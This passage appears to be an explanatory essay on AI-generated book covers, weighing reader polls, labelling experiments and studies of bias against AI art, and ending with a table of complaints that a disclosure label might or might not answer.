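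Small presses are a harder case, because they do sometimes commission covers. Stephanie Johnson, whose book temporarily lost its place in the Ockham awards over an AI cover, defended her publisher to The Spinoff, saying that large companies publish less than they used to and writers need the small ones to survive. Todd Atticus, a cover designer who dislikes AI covers, told the same site that he understood the appeal for a small publisher short of money. Neither argument applies to a company like Bloomsbury, which could easily have paid for a painted wolf.

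Nobody has good figures on how often publishers of any size make this choice. *Publishing and Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, reports that 50.7% of publishers that use AI use it for images. That figure excludes publishers that don't use AI, and the images may have replaced commissions, stock photographs or nothing.

Damonza doesn't deny that some people will lose out. The designer compares image generators to computer graphics in film, which put puppet makers and set builders out of work but, in the designer's view, made films look better. An illustrator could accept this and still object, because she is among those who could lose work.

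### Is a cover just packaging?

Some critics object that AI-made covers deceive readers, who assume a person made the picture and would want to know if that wasn't true. New Zealand's booksellers took this view during the Ockham dispute, and some parents share it. NC State University's *How Parents and Kids Really Feel About AI-Generated Images in Children’s Books* (2025) describes a study of 13 families in which parents wanted a clear notice on the cover if AI had made the pictures, so that they could decide whether to buy the book.

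Defenders of AI-made covers reply that people buy the book, not its wrapping. Damonza's *Your Readers Don't Care if Your Book Cover Uses AI* calls the cover "just the packaging" and says readers look at it for two or three seconds to decide whether the story is their kind of thing. Damonza sells covers, but the book designers Peter Mendelsund and David Alworth also called many covers "commodity packages" in 2020, as The Hindu noted, because covers have always recycled drawings and photographs from elsewhere. Few readers have ever asked whether the castle on a fantasy novel came from one photograph or several.

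Damonza cites its own polls, the only direct test of book covers available, as evidence that readers don't care. For each poll, the studio showed 30 to 50 readers of a genre two or three covers and asked which they would be more likely to click on. *Reader Poll Results on Generative AI on Book Covers* reports that the cover with AI elements won one poll by 36 to 14, a margin that chance would produce less than one time in 300, and another by 17 to 13, which could easily be luck. Readers commented on genre and looks, and hardly at all on how the covers were made.

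The studio chose the covers and sells the kind that won. It also blurred the covers in the published results, so nobody else can judge whether the pairs were fairly matched. A bigger problem is that it doesn't say whether it told readers which covers involved AI. If it didn't, the lack of objections shows only that readers hadn't noticed. The studio partly admits this when it says that readers either don't see the generated elements or don't care, "probably both".

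*Beauty Is Human* shows how much that distinction matters. It analyses a test in which 11,123 people guessed whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was made by a person or by AI, typically getting 60% right, and then named a favourite. People were about 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human if it was their own favourite, whether a person or AI had made it. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% still chose an AI picture as their favourite, a smaller share than among its admirers. In every group, including the most hostile, at least a third of people had an AI-made favourite that they believed a person had made.

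Some people care how pictures are made and are mistaken about the origin of one they love. When Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 US residents to imagine learning that AI alone had made their favourite work of art, 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings wouldn't change, and nearly 5% said they would like it more. With so small a sample, the 62% has a margin of error of about eight points. Respondents were also thinking of works such as *The Starry Night* or *Hamilton*, which most people love much more than a novel's cover.

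Another weakness of the packaging argument is that readers use the cover to guess what is inside. An author with an AI cover may have written every word and still lose readers who assume otherwise, as Johnson feared she would. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked for such suspicion in 863 reviews that gave Amazon bestsellers three stars or fewer. Reviewers alleged AI authorship in 4.4% of them. The share was highest for books on generative AI, at 35.1%. Gardening books came second, at 5.7%, and the clues there included AI-generated pictures and authors who didn't seem to exist.

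A bad picture can make readers doubt the text. Damonza itself warns that a cover that looks noticeably AI-made can suggest that the author cut corners elsewhere. Such doubts seem to be fairly rare, even among readers who disliked the book, but they would be damaging where they arose. *Explaining Consumer Preferences for AI- and Human-Authored Books* describes an experiment in which about 1,500 US adults preferred human-written books to AI-generated ones in every genre tested.

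### The same picture with a different label

To find out whether people dislike AI pictures or only the idea of them, researchers show the same kind of picture with different labels. In *Will people embrace AI art?* (March 2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues asked 60 young adults in China, none of them art students, to rate 80 AI-made paintings from 1 to 9. Forty carried the label "Created by AI" and forty carried an invented painter's name. Another group had rated the same paintings without labels and found the two sets equally good.

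The participants liked the "human" paintings more and rated them more creative, beautiful and refined. Zhang and colleagues report a gap in liking of 0.73 standard deviations (d = 0.73). That is probably too high, because it matches the formula for two separate groups, and here the same people rated both sets. The formula for repeated ratings gives about 0.5, which would mean roughly seven in ten participants preferred the paintings with a human name. The gap was smaller among people who felt more positive about AI.

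The wider literature supports the result of this small experiment. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled dozens of studies from 2017 to 2024. Labelling a picture as AI-made had a small effect on how much people liked it and how they saw its colours, and a moderate effect on how much meaning and skill they found in it. The effects varied a lot. According to Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, they were stronger among older people and in online studies. A label might therefore do less harm to a young adult fantasy novel than to a literary novel with older readers, but nobody seems to have tested this with covers.

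De Rooij also told Dolan that many of the experiments present AI as a lone artist, which few real artists would recognise. AI doesn't usually make covers alone either, since a designer chooses the picture, alters it and adds the type. People seem to judge such collaborations less harshly. In the experiments reported in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, they valued art described as a collaboration between a person and AI more than art described as AI-made, but less than art described as human-made. Of Béchard and Kreiman's respondents, 42% would consider people who use AI to be artists only if they gave it significant guidance, and another 13% would do so unconditionally.

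### What people pay when they know

People don't always pay less for a picture they like less. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but saying so didn't commit them to paying more.

In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, and a second AI designed others without human help. Then 845 people tried some of the games and stated, with real money at stake, what they would pay to play each one instead of a plainer version. Buyers who didn't know who had designed the games offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's than for the participants', and buyers who knew offered 6.0 cents more. That difference is far too small to be evidence that the information mattered.

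This is the best evidence that people's stated preference for human work disappears when they buy, but it comes from games, not book covers. The buyers had already played each game and knew whether it was fun, so its origin told them little, whereas someone shopping for a novel hasn't read it yet. The human designers had also used AI to write the code, so no buyer was offered a game made entirely by people.

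Advertisements have more in common with covers, since both have a second or two to win a click. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarises experiments in which ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts. Disclosing the use of AI cut clicks by 31.5%. If both figures applied to the same ad, it would get 119 clicks for every 100 on an expert's ad, and about 82 if viewers were told that AI made it.

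News images resemble covers in one respect, since they accompany somebody else's writing. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a similar AI image, and labelled only some of the AI images. On average, which version people saw hardly changed how many wanted the outlet's newsletter. But people who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when they saw the real photograph. Some of them may have already distrusted the outlet and suspected the picture for that reason, so the belief itself may have reduced demand by less than 10 points.

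This result is awkward for authors because a human-made cover that looks AI-generated may put readers off as much as an AI cover would, while an AI cover that nobody suspects may not put them off at all.

### "Bland slop"

Writing about the Ockham covers in The Spinoff, Atticus admitted that it is easy to hate AI when it threatens your job, but added that it is easier still when the work is bad. Foley (2026) likewise reports in Creative Bloq's *Is AI destroying the art and magic of children's books?* that parents are struggling to avoid a flood of poor AI picture books.

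Savo's book shows how an AI picture can go wrong and how hard it is to assign the blame. The cover has stone lions outside the Boston Public Library, where there are none, and the building in one of the pictures doesn't look like the real library. But Savo's text also puts the lions there, so an illustrator working from it might well have drawn them without looking up the building. Mary Coffey, an art historian at Dartmouth College, told Hughes that the mistake didn't bother her much because paintings invent things all the time. She wanted to know whether someone had made the choices in the picture and could answer for them.

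Designers who use AI mostly agree that many AI covers are bad. Damonza blames the lack of a designer and says that a model left to itself produces "extraordinarily average" work. James Helps, a cover designer who works with Midjourney, said on The Creative Penn, a podcast for authors, that artists find the tool easier to use because they know the vocabulary. The author behind StoryQuest Books says that a children's book illustrated entirely with AI won a parents' award in 2025. One award isn't much evidence, but it shows that AI pictures can satisfy judges who look at a lot of children's books.

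The experiments don't show that AI pictures are generally worse, at least at first sight. In the test behind *Beauty Is Human*, the two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-made, although people who make AI art had submitted them and presumably sent in good ones. In a live campaign reported in INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), pictures from a specially designed AI system got more clicks than those of human designers. They also got more clicks than pictures from a model tuned only for beauty. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI label alone lowers people's ratings, so critics should be a little cautious about their own judgements. Atticus, for example, knew how the Ockham covers had been made before he judged them.

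These tests all measure first impressions. An illustrator who reads the manuscript closely may include a detail that readers won't understand until chapter thirty, and click counts would not measure its value.

They also test one picture at a time, so they can't show whether AI makes covers more alike. Atticus's "bland" and Banerjee's "generic" are complaints about covers as a group. Damonza replies that readers want familiarity, because they take a cover that looks like other romances as a sign of another romance. That is true, and designers were copying one another's covers long before 2022. But each author gains by looking familiar while readers as a group lose variety, and a tool that produces the average of existing covers in a minute makes the familiar choice easier. It also makes strange covers easier to produce, so whether covers become more alike depends on what publishers ask for.

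### What a label could put right

Many people on both sides treat disclosure as the remedy, but it answers only some of the complaints.

| Complaint | Would a label on the cover meet it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| Readers thought a person had made the picture | Yes | Nothing else is needed |
| Readers now doubt the text as well | Partly, if the label also states who wrote the book | A mark for human-written books |
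| Artists never agreed to the training | No | A model trained with artists' permission |
| Artists got no money for the training | No | Payment, though it might be tiny |
| A publisher could afford an illustrator and didn't hire one | No | A no-AI clause in the author's contract |
| The picture is ugly or wrong | No, since readers can often see that for themselves | A designer who checks the result |
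| Covers look alike | No | Publishers who will risk an unfamiliar one |

A label would still help people who object to the training or the lost commissions, because they could refuse to buy the book. But too few of them may do so to change a publisher's mind, since buyers in the games experiment cared little.

Labels also put honest authors at a disadvantage. If telling people about AI reduces clicks by anything like 31.5%, an author who admits to generating her cover will lose sales to one who keeps quiet. That is a reason to apply the same rule to everyone and to doubt that voluntary labels will spread. However, Adena and colleagues found that a label slightly reduced the penalty for a suspected AI image, so readers may be a little more forgiving of an author who discloses AI use than of one they suspect of hiding it.

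The wording of the disclosure probably matters too. "Made with AI" could describe a cover that took one prompt or a painting with a generated sky, and readers may assume the former and wonder whether AI wrote the text too. "Written by Jane Smith, cover designed by Ann Jones using AI images" would tell them more and answer Coffey's question about who made the choices. Researchers at NC State University found that most parents and children didn't notice or use small labels under each picture, and that some found them distracting, so one line on the cover would probably help more than a label under every picture.
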